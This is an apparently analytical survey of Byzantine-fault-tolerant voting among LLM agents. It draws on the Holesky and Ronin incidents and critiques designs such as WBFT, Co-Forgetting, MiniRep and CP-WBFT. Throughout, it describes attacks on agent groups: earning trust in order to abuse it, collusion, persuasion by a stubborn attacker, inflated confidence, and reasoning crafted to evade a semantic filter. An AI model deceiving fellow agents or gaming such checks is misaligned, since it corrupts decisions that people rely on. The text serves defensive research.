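The worst case occurred on Holesky, a network for testing Ethereum's software with worthless coins. Developers activated an upgrade there on 24 February 2025. Each Ethereum node runs a second program that executes transactions and checks that blocks are valid. Beiko and Havel (2025), in *Holešky Pectra Incident Post-Mortem*, trace the failure to three of these programs, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, which had the wrong address for the contract that receives deposits and therefore accepted an invalid block. Two others, Erigon and Reth, rejected it.

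The three programs came from separate teams but had similar configuration errors, and most validators depended on one of the three. ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* reports that the invalid branch won a checkpoint vote with 71% of the weight. One more successful vote would have made the branch final. Operators prevented this by switching off their validators. According to Ethereum Foundation's *Pectra Testnets Incidents Reports*, the Lighthouse team did so promptly, and ChainSafe followed about an hour and a half after the upgrade. Before that, ChainSafe had helped by accident, because an unrelated bug had kept validators with 5 or 6% of the weight offline.

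Until it understood the problem, ChainSafe hurried to get those validators voting again so that the network could reach finality. It later concluded that operators should check a chain before helping to finalise it.

The slashing rules then made recovery harder. Suppose the invalid checkpoint is number 100, and a validator has voted from 100 to 101. On the valid branch, the last justified checkpoint is 99. To help justify a new checkpoint on that branch, the validator must vote from 99 to, say, 105, which surrounds its earlier vote. It could be slashed for this, although its vote for the invalid branch had broken no rule. Buterin and Griffith's proof that validators can always make progress did not help, because in the proof they build on the highest justified checkpoint, and on Holesky that checkpoint was invalid.

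Three days later, only about 10% of the weight was on the valid branch, according to Beiko's remarks at a developers' meeting summarised in Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* (2025). The developers agreed to turn off the protections that keep validators from breaking the rules, accept the slashing and vote together on the valid branch. They tried this on 28 February, but too few validators took part. Meanwhile, nodes had to keep data for thousands of competing branches. Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* reports that storage on Lighthouse nodes grew from about 20 gigabytes to more than a terabyte, and that many nodes crashed, which reduced participation further.

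Operators gradually moved enough validators to the valid branch for it to reach finality on 10 March, two weeks after the upgrade. By then so many validators were due to leave that the queue would have taken about a year and a half to clear, so the developers replaced Holesky with a new test network. One participant in the meeting doubted that the exercise could be repeated on the main network, where deposits are real money and owners would have to accept the slashing of most of them.

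### Five signatures from one company

Besides a software fault like Holesky's, validators can share a controller, as they did at the Ronin bridge in 2022. Ronin is a blockchain built for the game *Axie Infinity*, and the bridge held coins that players had moved to it from Ethereum. The bridge released coins when five of its nine validators signed a withdrawal. Each validator had one vote and no deposit, and their signatures authorised payments.

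On 23 March 2022, thieves produced five valid signatures and took 173,600 ETH and $25.5 million in a digital currency tied to the dollar, worth about $600 million in total. Sky Mavis, the game's developer, ran four of the nine validators, and the thieves got all four keys by breaking into its systems. The fifth signature came from a validator belonging to Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's users. Sky Mavis later said that Axie DAO had allowed it to sign on the DAO's behalf in November 2021, to help with a surge in traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. The theft was discovered six days after it happened, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ETH.

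The thieves had to compromise only one organisation, not the five that the threshold suggested. Sky Mavis later raised the threshold to eight, which would have forced the same thieves to get three more signatures. Revoking one forgotten permission would also have stopped them, at no cost. Slashing would probably not have deterred them, because the signatures were genuine and the penalty would have fallen on the owners of the stolen keys.

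Overlapping control is common even among careful operators. ChainSafe ran 100,000 of Holesky's original validators, all of which relied on Geth. Counting validators would have given 100,000 separate voters, but one configuration error was enough to make them all vote wrongly. ChainSafe has since made plans to divide its validators equally among five programs, so that a fault in any one would affect only a fifth of them.

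A group of AI agents needs the same kind of audit before anybody relies on its one-third limit. Suppose a company has five suppliers that each provide two agents to vote on payments, with equal weights. Each supplier has 20% of the vote, so the group can tolerate one dishonest supplier. But if four suppliers use the same language model, a flaw in that model could affect 80% of the vote, more than enough to approve a forged invoice. If one contractor holds the signing keys for two suppliers, that contractor has 40% and can block every decision. The company has to add up the weight behind each controller, program and set of credentials separately, and every total has to be less than a third.

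## WBFT and Co-Forgetting: trust weights for language model agents

Ethereum's validators buy their voting weight, but in many designs for AI agents, an agent earns it by giving good answers and behaving reliably. Someone then has to judge the answers, and an agent can behave well to gain influence and then misuse it. Two designs from 2025 use such trust weights. In WBFT, language models vote on answers to users' questions, and in Co-Forgetting, agents vote on which shared memories to delete.

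### How WBFT assigns votes

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models*, designed Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance (WBFT) for networks of language models, some of which may be malicious. They argue that equal votes, as in PBFT, ignore how much models differ in ability and honesty. The weight that agent i gives agent j is

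W_ij = αA_ij + βB_ij, with α + β = 1

A_ij is agent j's share of the response-quality scores that agent i has given, and B_ij is its share of the trust scores. If α and β are both 0.5, an agent with 20% of the quality points and 10% of the trust points has 15% of the vote.

A new network has no record to judge its models by, so Luo and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to score ten models on memory, everyday tasks, art, logic and programming. The averages were close, from 77.6 out of 100 for SparkDesk V4.0 to 88.7 for Qwen 2.5, but a statistical rescaling widened the gaps. Luo and colleagues list Qwen with 20.6% of the quality weight and SparkDesk with 2.7%. If trust were equal and α and β were both 0.5, the three highest-rated models would hold 41% of the vote. Ten models with equal votes can tolerate any three faults, but with these weights the failure of those three would exceed the one-third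 limit.

A round has six steps:

1. A user sends a question to any of the models, which becomes the leader for that round.
2. The leader sets every voter's weight according to its performance in the previous round.
3. The leader writes an answer and sends it to the other voters with the question.
4. Each voter writes its own answer and votes "yes" unless it rates its own answer higher. It sends the leader both the vote and the answer.
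5. If the "yes" votes, including the leader's own, carry more than two thirds of the weight, the leader combines them into a signed proof and sends it to the voters.
6. The voters check the proof and confirm it. Once the confirmations reach two thirds of the weight, the leader adds the answer to its own chain of records.

The leader can then use the answers and votes it has received to rescore the other models. The leader changes because users send their questions to different models.

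Before a vote, WBFT sorts the models into clusters by their trust scores and how quickly their messages arrive. One trusted, fast model votes on behalf of each cluster and passes the result to the rest. In the tests, five of the ten models voted. This reduces the number of messages, but five voters can tolerate only one fault, however the leader weights their votes.

The vote also may not choose the best answer. An answer passes if it is at least as good as those of voters with more than two thirds of the weight, so voters with almost a third of the weight may have better ones. Jo and Park (2025) make this objection to WBFT and similar designs in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*. They also point out that several bad leaders in a row would cause long delays, because each new attempt requires more slow calls to language models.

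### When each leader has its own weights

PBFT's quorums overlap because every node counts votes the same way. In WBFT, each leader has its own weights, so two leaders can record contradictory decisions, like the two departments with different weight tables.

Luo and colleagues' proof that decisions never conflict covers only decisions by the same leader. This may be enough for a question-answering service, where two users can receive different answers without much harm. But a company that pays invoices needs a single decision on each invoice, whichever agent leads.

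Even a single leader can cause a conflict if it is free to change the weights. Suppose a faulty agent, A, leads a group of four. It gives itself 40% of the vote, B 30%, and C and D 15% each, and gets B to approve one answer. It then swaps the weights of B and C and gets C to approve a contradictory answer under the same number. Each answer has 70% of the weight behind it, though only A supported both. PBFT would have prevented one faulty agent in four from breaking the agreement this way.

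The proof doesn't cover this because it assumes that all 3f + 1 nodes have equal votes. The voters check the leader's proof, but WBFT has no step in which they agree on the weights behind it. They could fix this by agreeing on one table of weights before each round, though that would require another decision. The faulty agents would then have to hold less than a third of the weight in that table.

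### WBFT's test results

Luo and colleagues compared WBFT with PBFT and two later designs. Vote as Proof runs several chains in parallel, and ABC-PBFT selects reliable nodes in advance. Luo and colleagues treated measuring trust as outside the scope of their study and drew the trust weights from a normal distribution instead.

The WBFT paper defines "consensus security" as the chance that a leader's answer gets more than two thirds of the vote. When each voter had a 90% chance of saying "yes", the other designs succeeded more than 98% of the time, and WBFT improved on them by 1.2%. This measures how often the group approves an answer, so a group that approved every malicious answer would score 100%.

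The calculation also treats an agent's weight as unrelated to how it votes, so it leaves out the benefit trust weights are meant to provide, which is to give malicious agents less influence. If weight and vote are unrelated, unequal weights only make the total less predictable, because more depends on a few voters. In Luo and colleagues' formula, greater inequality makes approval less likely whenever each voter's chance of saying "yes" is above two thirds. They report the opposite, and justify it by comparing the two-thirds threshold with the average trust weight of 0.1, but the formula compares the threshold with the chance of a "yes".

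In the simulations, WBFT took 27% to 83% less time per decision than the other designs. Much of that reduction probably comes from having fewer voters and starting each round before the previous one ends, neither of which requires trust weights.

The volunteers also rated the final answers. Their satisfaction was 20.5% higher with WBFT than with a single model chosen at random, and 8.8% higher than with several models and no consensus protocol. In another test, four models wrote instructions for avoiding 20 road accidents and voted on one another's proposals. The volunteers gave the winning instructions an average of 92.25 out of 100, while the individual models averaged between 86 and 88. These results suggest that choosing among several answers improves quality. They are weaker evidence of resistance to attack. The ratings also came from the same 15 volunteers whose scores were used to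 set the weights.

### Co-Forgetting: voting to delete a memory

Agents that work together for a long time collect notes, many of which become useless. Duong (2025), in *PBFT-Backed Semantic Voting for Multi-Agent Memory Pruning*, describes Co-Forgetting, in which agents vote on whether to keep or delete each shared note. Each agent bases its vote on how recently the note was used and on its relevance as estimated by DistilBERT, a small language model.

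Each agent has a weight w, which reflects its expertise or reliability. The score for deleting a note is the total weight of the agents that vote to delete it, and Duong also allows for scaling each weight by a confidence score. The score must reach the threshold

Q = α × (total weight of the active agents), with α above 0.5 and at most 1

An agent is active if it takes part in the vote. A deletion must also get 2f + 1 matching votes in a separate PBFT-style count.

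Duong tested four agents, with α set to two thirds. Two planning agents had a weight of 1.5 each, and the other two had a weight of 1 each. The total weight was 5, so the threshold was 3.33 when all four took part. Any three agents had a combined weight of at least 3.5, and no two had more than 3. The weighted rule therefore gave the same result as the PBFT count, which already required three votes out of four. Unless confidence scores reduced some of the weights, the test couldn't show whether weighting helps.

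After 500 rounds, the agents' memory was 52% smaller than Duong projected it would have been without deletions. The group's decisions matched human judgments on 88% of 200 notes. Duong did not test the parts of the system separately, so it is unclear how much voting contributed to these results. Duong also mentions a 16% improvement in accuracy, along with what looks like a leftover drafting note that the baseline still had to be defined, which is a reason to treat the other figures with caution.

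In some runs, one of the four agents stayed silent or voted against its own judgment. The group still reached a decision on every note in 92% of those rounds. PBFT should tolerate one such fault, and Duong attributes the failures to timeouts when the faulty agent's vote was needed for a quorum. That vote was probably needed because agents in Co-Forgetting vote on their opinions, so honest agents can disagree. In PBFT, honest nodes support any valid request that the leader announces, so three honest nodes are enough. If three honest agents in Co-Forgetting split two to one over a note, neither side can reach the required three votes without the faulty agent.

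### What the fixed count repairs

The weighted threshold would be unsafe on its own, because it depends on which agents are active. Suppose the network splits Duong's four agents into two pairs, each with one planning agent and one other, and each pair can count its own votes. Each pair has an active weight of 2.5, so its threshold is 1.67. If both members agree, their combined weight of 2.5 exceeds the threshold, so one pair can delete a note while the other keeps it. Raising α, even to 1, doesn't help because each pair is unanimous.

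The PBFT count prevents this because it requires 2f + 1 votes, which is three, even when the other agents are unreachable, so neither pair can delete anything until the network recovers. That sacrifices liveness for safety, which is sensible for a deletion that nobody can undo.

But the PBFT count doesn't make the agents agree on who was active. Suppose the four agents have weights of 4, 1, 1 and 1, and the three light ones vote to delete a note, which gives them the three matching votes PBFT requires. An agent that has heard from the heavy agent calculates a threshold of 4.67 and keeps the note, because the votes to delete it weigh only 3. An agent that hasn't heard from the heavy agent calculates a threshold of 2 and deletes it. To prevent this, the agents would have to agree on the list of active members as well as the votes, or calculate the threshold from the weight of all members.

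Duong's program avoids some of these conflicts because a single coordinator applies the final decisions. The group then depends on that coordinator, which could delete notes without a proper vote if it were faulty.

### Earning trust in order to abuse it

Even when all agents share exactly the same table of weights, those weights may not predict how an agent will behave, because it can answer honestly until it has a heavy vote and then start lying. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which ten agents look for the centre of a circle. Seven honest agents correctly answer (3, −1), and three malicious ones answer (3, 1). If each malicious agent has earned a weight of 3 and each honest agent has a weight of 1, the wrong answer wins by 9 to 7. With equal votes, three faulty agents out of ten would be within the limit.

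Zhang and colleagues' system, MiniRep, therefore checks each new answer before counting it. It compares the answer with the others, has a small language model judge whether it is correct, and looks for signs of manipulation. An agent whose answer looks bad loses influence at once, even if its past answers were good. MiniRep also limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same model, so that they don't count as independent sources.

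They compared MiniRep with four existing reputation systems and three simpler methods, using groups of ten agents, three of which were malicious. On competition mathematics problems, MiniRep averaged 62% correct under attack, compared with 54% for the best alternative. Its advantage was smaller on programming tasks when attackers first built up a reputation. It beat the best alternative by 1 to 3 percentage points in five of eight such tests, tied in two and lost in one. When nobody attacked, a simple majority was the best of the seven alternatives on three of the four measures, so the older reputation systems often did no better than equal votes.

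An agent with a bad record can also leave and rejoin under a new name. It gains from this whenever newcomers get more weight than it had left. Starting newcomers at the lowest weight would remove the advantage, but it would also give honest newcomers almost no influence. MiniRep avoids the problem by assuming that every agent keeps a permanent identity, which isn't guaranteed in an open network.

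Agents that rate one another can also trade praise. *GroupGuard* (2026) describes attackers who repeatedly endorse each other's views and question anyone who disagrees, to make a false opinion look unanimous. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested two colluders who cheated in every exchange, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most of the language models, the other agents still did better than the colluders, because they compared reports and stopped cooperating with agents that kept cheating.

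*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that each agent start from its own observations and give less weight to other agents' reports. This limits the effect of any one false report, although many colluders might still outweigh the agent's own experience unless the system caps their total influence. Each agent also ends up with its own trust scores, which is fine for choosing a partner but unsafe for counting a quorum. In WBFT, colluders wouldn't need to rate each other highly, because a faulty leader could give its accomplices most of the vote directly.

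### One stubborn agent

Trust can also affect a decision before the vote, because agents may change their minds during discussion. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, using a model that sociologists developed for human groups. In each round, an agent forms its new belief by mixing its original belief, its current belief and its neighbours' beliefs, weighting each neighbour's belief by how much it trusts that neighbour.

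Suppose all the honest agents start out certain that an invoice is forged, while one attacker insists that it is genuine. In each round, the honest agents adopt a weighted average of the group's views, with 10% of the weight on the attacker's. This moves them a tenth of the remaining distance towards the attacker each time, so they are 65% of the way there after ten rounds and eventually agree completely. Cutting the attacker's weight to 1% only delays this. If the honest agents also give their original belief a weight of 20% in every round, they stop 29% of the way to the attacker's view when the attacker's share is 10%, and 4% of the way when it is 1%. Low trust therefore protects a group much better if its members also keep giving some weight to their original beliefs.

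Abedini and colleagues tested six language models in groups of four to eight agents. One agent in each group had instructions to defend a wrong answer. The agents discussed 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about choosing the right software tool for a task, for ten rounds each. The study counted an attack on an honest agent as successful if the agent started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. It included only questions that the group got right without an attacker in this measure.

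In groups of six, the attack success rate was 33% when all agents could talk to each other. It was 65% when all messages went through the attacker, and 24% when they went through an honest agent. Many agent systems have one coordinator that talks to all the others, so a compromised coordinator can do a lot of damage even if its vote counts no more than any other agent's.

They then gave each agent a trust score, showed it to the others beside that agent's messages, and told them to follow the most trusted agents instead of the majority. The scores came from ten warm-up questions with known answers and stayed fixed afterwards. This worked well against an attacker that always lied, but an attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly entered the discussion with a high score. In a final version, the system's owner kept updating the scores by checking answers to a random 20% of the later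 questions. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | No trust scores | Fixed scores, attacker always lies | Fixed scores, attacker earns trust first | Updated scores, attacker earns trust first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

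With fixed trust scores, an attacker that earned trust first succeeded far more often than one in a group without scores. For GPT-OSS-120B, the attacker's success rate rose from 9% to 95%. Updating the scores helped a lot, but three of the five models were still more vulnerable than without scores. Abedini and colleagues describe this as the worst case, because the attacker knew which questions were part of the warm-up. The updates also require known answers, so a company using this method for invoices would have to check about one in five itself.

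### Using trust to rank answers

It is safer to count the agents' votes equally toward the quorum, as in PBFT, and use trust scores only to decide who proposes first. A faulty agent with a high trust score could then waste time or make a poor proposal, but it couldn't get two contradictory decisions approved. The others would replace it as leader in the usual way.

Jo and Park's DecentLLMs has no leader and uses scores only to rank answers. Worker agents answer the same question independently, and evaluator agents score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts or itself. Both groups send their messages by reliable broadcast, a protocol that keeps honest recipients from ending up with different versions of a message, even if its sender equivocates. The honest evaluators therefore have the same answers and scores, apply the same formula, and choose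 the same winner.

The formula is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. With a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. Suppose three honest evaluators give an answer 15, 16 and 18, and two dishonest ones give it 0. The average is 9.8, but the median is 15, an honest evaluator's score. The method works as long as most evaluators are honest. Dishonest evaluators can still shift the ranking a little, and honest ones may all overrate the same bad answer, but neither problem makes the honest evaluators choose different winners.

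DecentLLMs requires a known limit on message delays, and the evaluators must wait long enough for the slowest language model. A company that can't guarantee such a limit could collect the scores through PBFT, with 3f + 1 evaluators and equal votes, and then rank the answers.

The four agents that check invoices could work similarly. Trust scores would decide whose assessment goes to the others first, but payment would still require three votes, all counted equally. A trusted agent that defected would have only one vote, but it might persuade the others, as the stubborn attackers did. The company could reduce that risk by having every agent record its verdict before reading the others'.

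## Weighting votes by confidence or coherence: the claim of six faulty agents in seven

A trust score describes an agent's past behaviour, so an attacker can exploit it by behaving well for a while. Some designers instead weight each vote by how sure the agent is of its current answer. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim for this approach in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, published in the 2026 proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. They report that their method, CP-WBFT, can find the right answer when six of seven agents are Byzantine, whereas the classical limit for seven nodes is two.

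### Two ways to measure confidence

The simplest way to gauge an agent's confidence is to ask it. In one version of CP-WBFT, each agent solves the problem and rates its confidence from 0 to 1, with guidance on what the numbers mean. This works with any language model that accepts text.

The other version estimates confidence from the model's internal activity. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers (4,096 in a typical case). Zheng and colleagues take the lists from one layer, average them over all the tokens of the answer and compress the result to 256 numbers. A simple classifier, trained on answers marked right or wrong, then estimates the chance that the answer is right. On test questions, the best classifiers correctly judged 84–85% of maths answers and 93–95% of answers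 to safety questions. This version needs access to the inside of the model, which companies that sell models over the internet rarely give.

The agents then reach a decision in two steps:

1. Each agent looks at the agents it can exchange messages with, its neighbours, and adopts the answer of one that is more confident than itself.
2. The system chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters matters only if there is a tie.

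Because the second step uses an average, one agent with a confidence of 0.95 beats six with a confidence of 0.90. This is how a single right agent can win against six wrong ones, though a single wrong agent can win the same way.

### Six weaker models

Zheng and colleagues tested groups of seven agents, in which one agent was a stronger model and the other six were the "Byzantine" ones. Each group answered ten school-level maths problems and ten questions about safety, such as whether to answer a harmless request that sounds dangerous. The agents were connected in several ways, including a complete network, where every agent can talk to every other, and a star, where all messages go through a central agent. The table shows the share of agents that had the right answer before and after the exchange.

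| Network | Stated confidence, maths | Stated confidence, safety | Internal reading, either task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70% → 90% | 26% → 30% | 14% → 100% |
| Star, stronger model in the centre | 61% → 100% | 21% → 43% | 14% → 100% |
| Random | 64% → 91% | 24% → **23%** | 14% → 57% |
| Layered | 66% → 79% | 30% → 36% | 14% → 57% |
| Tree | 59% → 73% | 20% → **9%** | 14% → 57% |
| Chain | 70% → 81% | 31% → 31% | 14% → 43% |
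| Star, weaker model in the centre | 67% → 69% | 17% → **4%** | 14% → 29% |

With the internal reading, the system's final answer was right every time. With stated confidence, it was right on 90–100% of the maths problems but only 20–40% of the safety questions, and in three networks fewer agents had the right answer after the exchange than before it. Stated confidence may have been a poor guide on the safety questions because the prompt asked how appropriate it was to answer, not how likely the answer was to be right. It also made results slightly worse in two networks on a set of common-sense questions.

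The six "Byzantine" agents were older models (GPT-3.5-turbo beside one GPT-4o-mini, or LLaMA 3 beside one LLaMA 3.1) that answered as well as they could and reported their confidence honestly. In the maths tests where agents stated their confidence, 59–70% of all the agents were right before they exchanged anything, so on average more than half of the "Byzantine" ones were right. Zheng and colleagues also ran "traditional" agents, which failed once more than two or three of the seven were malicious. But those agents gave answers fixed in advance, so the experiment compared agents told to be wrong with agents that were often right.

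The internal reading had a harder starting point, with only one agent in seven (14%) correct. Zheng and colleagues chose questions that LLaMA 3.1 got right and LLaMA 3 got wrong, so a rule that always used LLaMA 3.1's answer would have scored 100%. The six copies of LLaMA 3 ran with the same instructions and settings, so they probably made much the same mistake each time, and the classifier mostly had to distinguish one right answer from one wrong one, ten times per task. Its success is good evidence that a model's internal activity can help to catch honest errors, but very little evidence about attackers.

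### Why the one-third bound still stands

The one-third bound applies when faulty nodes may do anything, including send conflicting messages to different nodes, so an experiment with much milder faults can't contradict it. A system can tolerate a larger share of faulty nodes when the faults are milder, such as when nodes crash but never send false messages.

With six faulty agents in seven, agreement among the honest agents is also trivial, because there is only one. But whoever reads the result still has to work out which answer to trust. Suppose a company asks seven agents whether an invoice is forged. Agent 1 answers "forged" and the other six answer "genuine", all with the same confidence and equally good explanations. The one honest agent could be agent 1, in which case the invoice is forged, or agent 2, in which case it is genuine. The company receives the same messages in both cases,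 so any rule it applies to them gives the same verdict in both and is wrong in one.

The company can escape this only with information that doesn't come from the agents. For some questions, anyone can check a proposed answer. If the question is which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to give 8,633, and one agent answers 89 and 97, anyone can do the multiplication. One right agent is then enough, however many others are wrong, and nobody needs to vote. The problems in Zheng and colleagues' tests had right answers that a good enough judge could recognise, and the classifier served as an imperfect judge. A company that can check an invoice with the supplier can likewise ignore the vote. If it has no such check, a lying agent can state a confidence of 1. The internal reading is harder to fake, but only if someone the company trusts runs the model and takes the reading, because an agent on a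 stranger's machine can report any number.

CP-WBFT didn't make the agents agree, either. With the internal reading, at least 43% of them still held a wrong answer at the end in five of the seven networks. The pattern fits a single step of copying. In a star with the right agent at the edge, only the centre can copy it, so two of the seven agents (29%) end up with the right answer. In a chain, its two neighbours can copy it, so three do (43%). The group's answer was right because the last step compared all the confidence scores in one place, but a faulty program there could have announced any answer.

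### The most accurate vote

When voters are honest, there is a good case for giving the better ones more weight, and the best weights have a formula. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and that the voters make their mistakes independently. If voter i is right with probability p, the vote that is most often right gives that voter a weight of

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

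and adopts the answer with more than half of the total weight. Statisticians call this quantity the log-odds. Nitzan and Paroush proved the result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Lloyd Shapley had found it separately a few years earlier.

A voter who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to say "forged" about a forged invoice as about a genuine one, so that vote multiplies the odds of forgery by 9. A "forged" vote from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. If the votes are independent, these factors multiply together, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which a weighted vote computes.

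Three agents with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 have weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the first agent has 73% of the total and decides alone. If it votes "genuine" and the other two vote "forged", the odds are 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1, that the invoice is genuine. The weighted vote is right 90% of the time. An equal-weight majority vote would be right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker agents would sometimes outvote the better one.

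This arrangement violates the fault bound, which requires any agent that might be faulty to hold less than a third of the weight. An attacker who took over the first agent would control every decision. Other weights wouldn't help, because no group of three can tolerate a Byzantine fault. The formula assumes that an agent's past accuracy predicts its next vote, while the fault bound holds however a faulty agent votes. A company has to decide whether it is more worried about honest mistakes or a hijacked agent.

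The conflict is less stark with more agents. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider five voters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Either of the best two alone is right 90% of the time, an equal vote 87.7% and the optimal weighted vote 92.7%. The formula gives each of the best two 39% of the weight, more than the fault bound allows. But weights of 26% for each of the best two and 16% for each of the others always give the same decision, because the outcome depends only on which groups of voters hold more than half the weight.

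Those flatter weights satisfy the bound for any one faulty agent. But to tolerate a fault in an agent with 26% of the weight, a quorum needs more than 63% rather than more than half. The two best agents together have 52%, so they can no longer decide a question without a third agent. Protecting against a lying agent therefore leaves some questions undecided that the accurate vote would have decided.

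An agent's weight also depends on the number of possible answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends the formula to K options, giving each agent a weight of ln((K − 1)p / (1 − p)). When there are more wrong answers to choose from, two agents are less likely to choose the same one by accident, so agreement between weak agents counts for more. With four options, the agent with an accuracy of 0.9 still outweighs the two with 0.6. With five they tie exactly, and with six the two weaker agents win if they agree.

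These results assume that voters err independently. For voters who tend to err together, Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping them into blocs, working out the best rule for each bloc and its accuracy, and then applying the formula to the blocs. For AI agents, the obvious blocs are groups that share a language model.

The formula also needs each agent's accuracy, and measuring that normally means grading many past answers. Ai and colleagues instead estimate accuracy from how often the models agree with one another, which beat a simple majority vote in their tests. This method would be risky with attackers in the group, because agents that always agree on a lie would look like agents that agree because they are right.

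An agent's stated confidence can serve as its own estimate of p for a given question. If the estimate is honest and accurate, the formula is the right way to use it. But the weight is infinite when p is 1, so an agent that claims certainty outvotes any number of agents that report some doubt.

### Rewarding agreement

A coherence weight is based on how consistent an agent's output is, rather than on how sure the agent says it is. The consistency may be internal to the output, and Zheng and colleagues describe their average over the whole answer as a measure of this kind. Other designs compare each agent's output with the rest of the group's and give more weight to those that agree more closely.

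The second kind adds less than it seems to. Suppose each agent's weight is the share of the other agents that agree with it. If seven agents split four to three over an invoice, each of the four agrees with three others and each of the three agrees with two, so the two sides' total weights are in the ratio 12 to 6. The larger side has 57% of the votes but 67% of the weight. With two options, this method never changes the winner, but it makes the winner look more certain and can push a narrow majority up to a threshold meant to require broad support. If three agents out of four mistake a forged invoice for a genuine one, the fourth, which noticed the forgery, gets no weight.

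Agreement is an even weaker signal if the agents have read one another's answers. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that wrong answers from peers misled initially correct models more effectively than right answers corrected initially wrong ones. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models conformed more to a consensus within their own assigned group, and more still when the majority claimed credentials. Both papers recommend basing any extra weight on evidence of performance, and the second advises collecting every agent's judgment before showing it anyone else's. Without that step, weighting votes by coherence partly rewards whichever agent answered first.

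Comparing explanations instead of verdicts can also exclude honest agents and admit attackers. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu and Ounis, 2026) presents a protocol that accepts a group's verdict as meaningful only if the agents' reasons are similar. A program converts each agent's text into a direction in space, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions, and the protocol accepts texts within 37 degrees of a central direction. A tenth of the honest agents' texts were more than 57 degrees from the centre. The attackers gave the same verdict as the honest agents but with corrupted reasoning, and their texts were typically between 33 and 49 degrees from the centre. The filter accepted 90% of the attacks designed to evade it.

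In a larger test, Xu and Ounis set each filter to reject 5% of honest texts. The filter based on meaning caught 0–8% of the attacks, while a much simpler comparison of wording caught 38–80%. A stricter answer format also helped, because it made honest texts about twenty times less spread out while the attacks stayed as far away as before. A company could get some of this benefit by having its agents fill in a form with fixed fields instead of writing a paragraph.

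Xu and Ounis also found an attack on their own protocol. Eight honest agents split five to three, with the majority saying that the evidence for a claim was insufficient. Two attackers joined the three who supported the claim, tying the vote at five each. The published tie-breaking rule favoured "support", the five supporters' reasons were similar enough, and the protocol certified the honest minority's verdict. Xu and Ounis fixed this by requiring a lead of at least one vote. The quorum was also too small. It was 2f + 1, where f is the number of faulty agents, so two faults gave a quorum of five, but ten agents need a quorum of seven to tolerate two faults. Neither side had seven votes, so a protocol with that quorum would have reported no decision.

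### Rewarding disagreement

*Coordination is Self-Defeating* (2026), a post on a forum for Ethereum research, proposes the opposite weighting. It is meant to deal with the shared software and cloud providers that can make validators fail together. Its remedy is to multiply each validator's deposit by

d = 1 − (correlation between the validator's recent outputs and the group's median output)

Correlation is 1 when two series rise and fall together and 0 when they are unrelated. According to the post's main theorem, fully coordinated attackers lose all their voting power, which removes the need to assume an honest majority.

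The theorem defines coordination as the attackers' correlation with the median of the whole group, but it should measure their correlation with one another, which is what makes them dangerous. Suppose ten validators with equal deposits report a price in four rounds. The seven honest ones report the true prices, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The three attackers have agreed to report 2, 4, 1 and 3. The median in each round is the honest value, because seven of the ten reported it. The honest validators' correlation with the median is 1, so their weight is 0. The attackers' correlation with it is 0, so they keep their full weight and hold all the voting power, even though they are perfectly coordinated.

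In practice, honest validators would differ a little. If their correlation with the median were 0.95, each would have a weight of 0.05, and the three attackers would still hold 90% of the total weight. The attackers could gain even more weight by moving in the opposite direction to everyone else, since a correlation of −1 gives a weight of 2.

The post's second defence ignores any value too far from the group's average. That average uses the same weights, so in this example the attackers set it and the rule excludes the honest validators. According to the post, coordination would already have removed the weight attackers need to move the average, but this relies on the theorem that fails. The post also claims that an attacker gains weight by moving towards the honest group, but under its own formula, moving towards the median lowers a validator's weight. The post acknowledges that validators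 with independent histories could coordinate for the first time in a single attack.

The idea is sound if the discount applies to a known common cause. MiniRep, for example, limits the combined weight of all agents that run on one model, which reduces the influence of a shared fault without penalizing agents for agreeing on a correct answer.

### Letting the receiver judge

The weakness of stated confidence is that the sender chooses the number. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested what happens to CP-WBFT when one agent exploits this, and proposed an alternative called Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which each agent judges the answers it receives. It works as follows:

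1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer, without a score, to its neighbours.
3. It scores each neighbour's answer by working through the problem itself and comparing.
4. It takes the neighbours that scored lower than its own answer and discards the worst of them, up to F in number, where F is the number of bad neighbours it must survive.
5. It reads the remaining answers with the scores it gave them, and either revises its own answer or keeps it.

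The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds, six in the tests.

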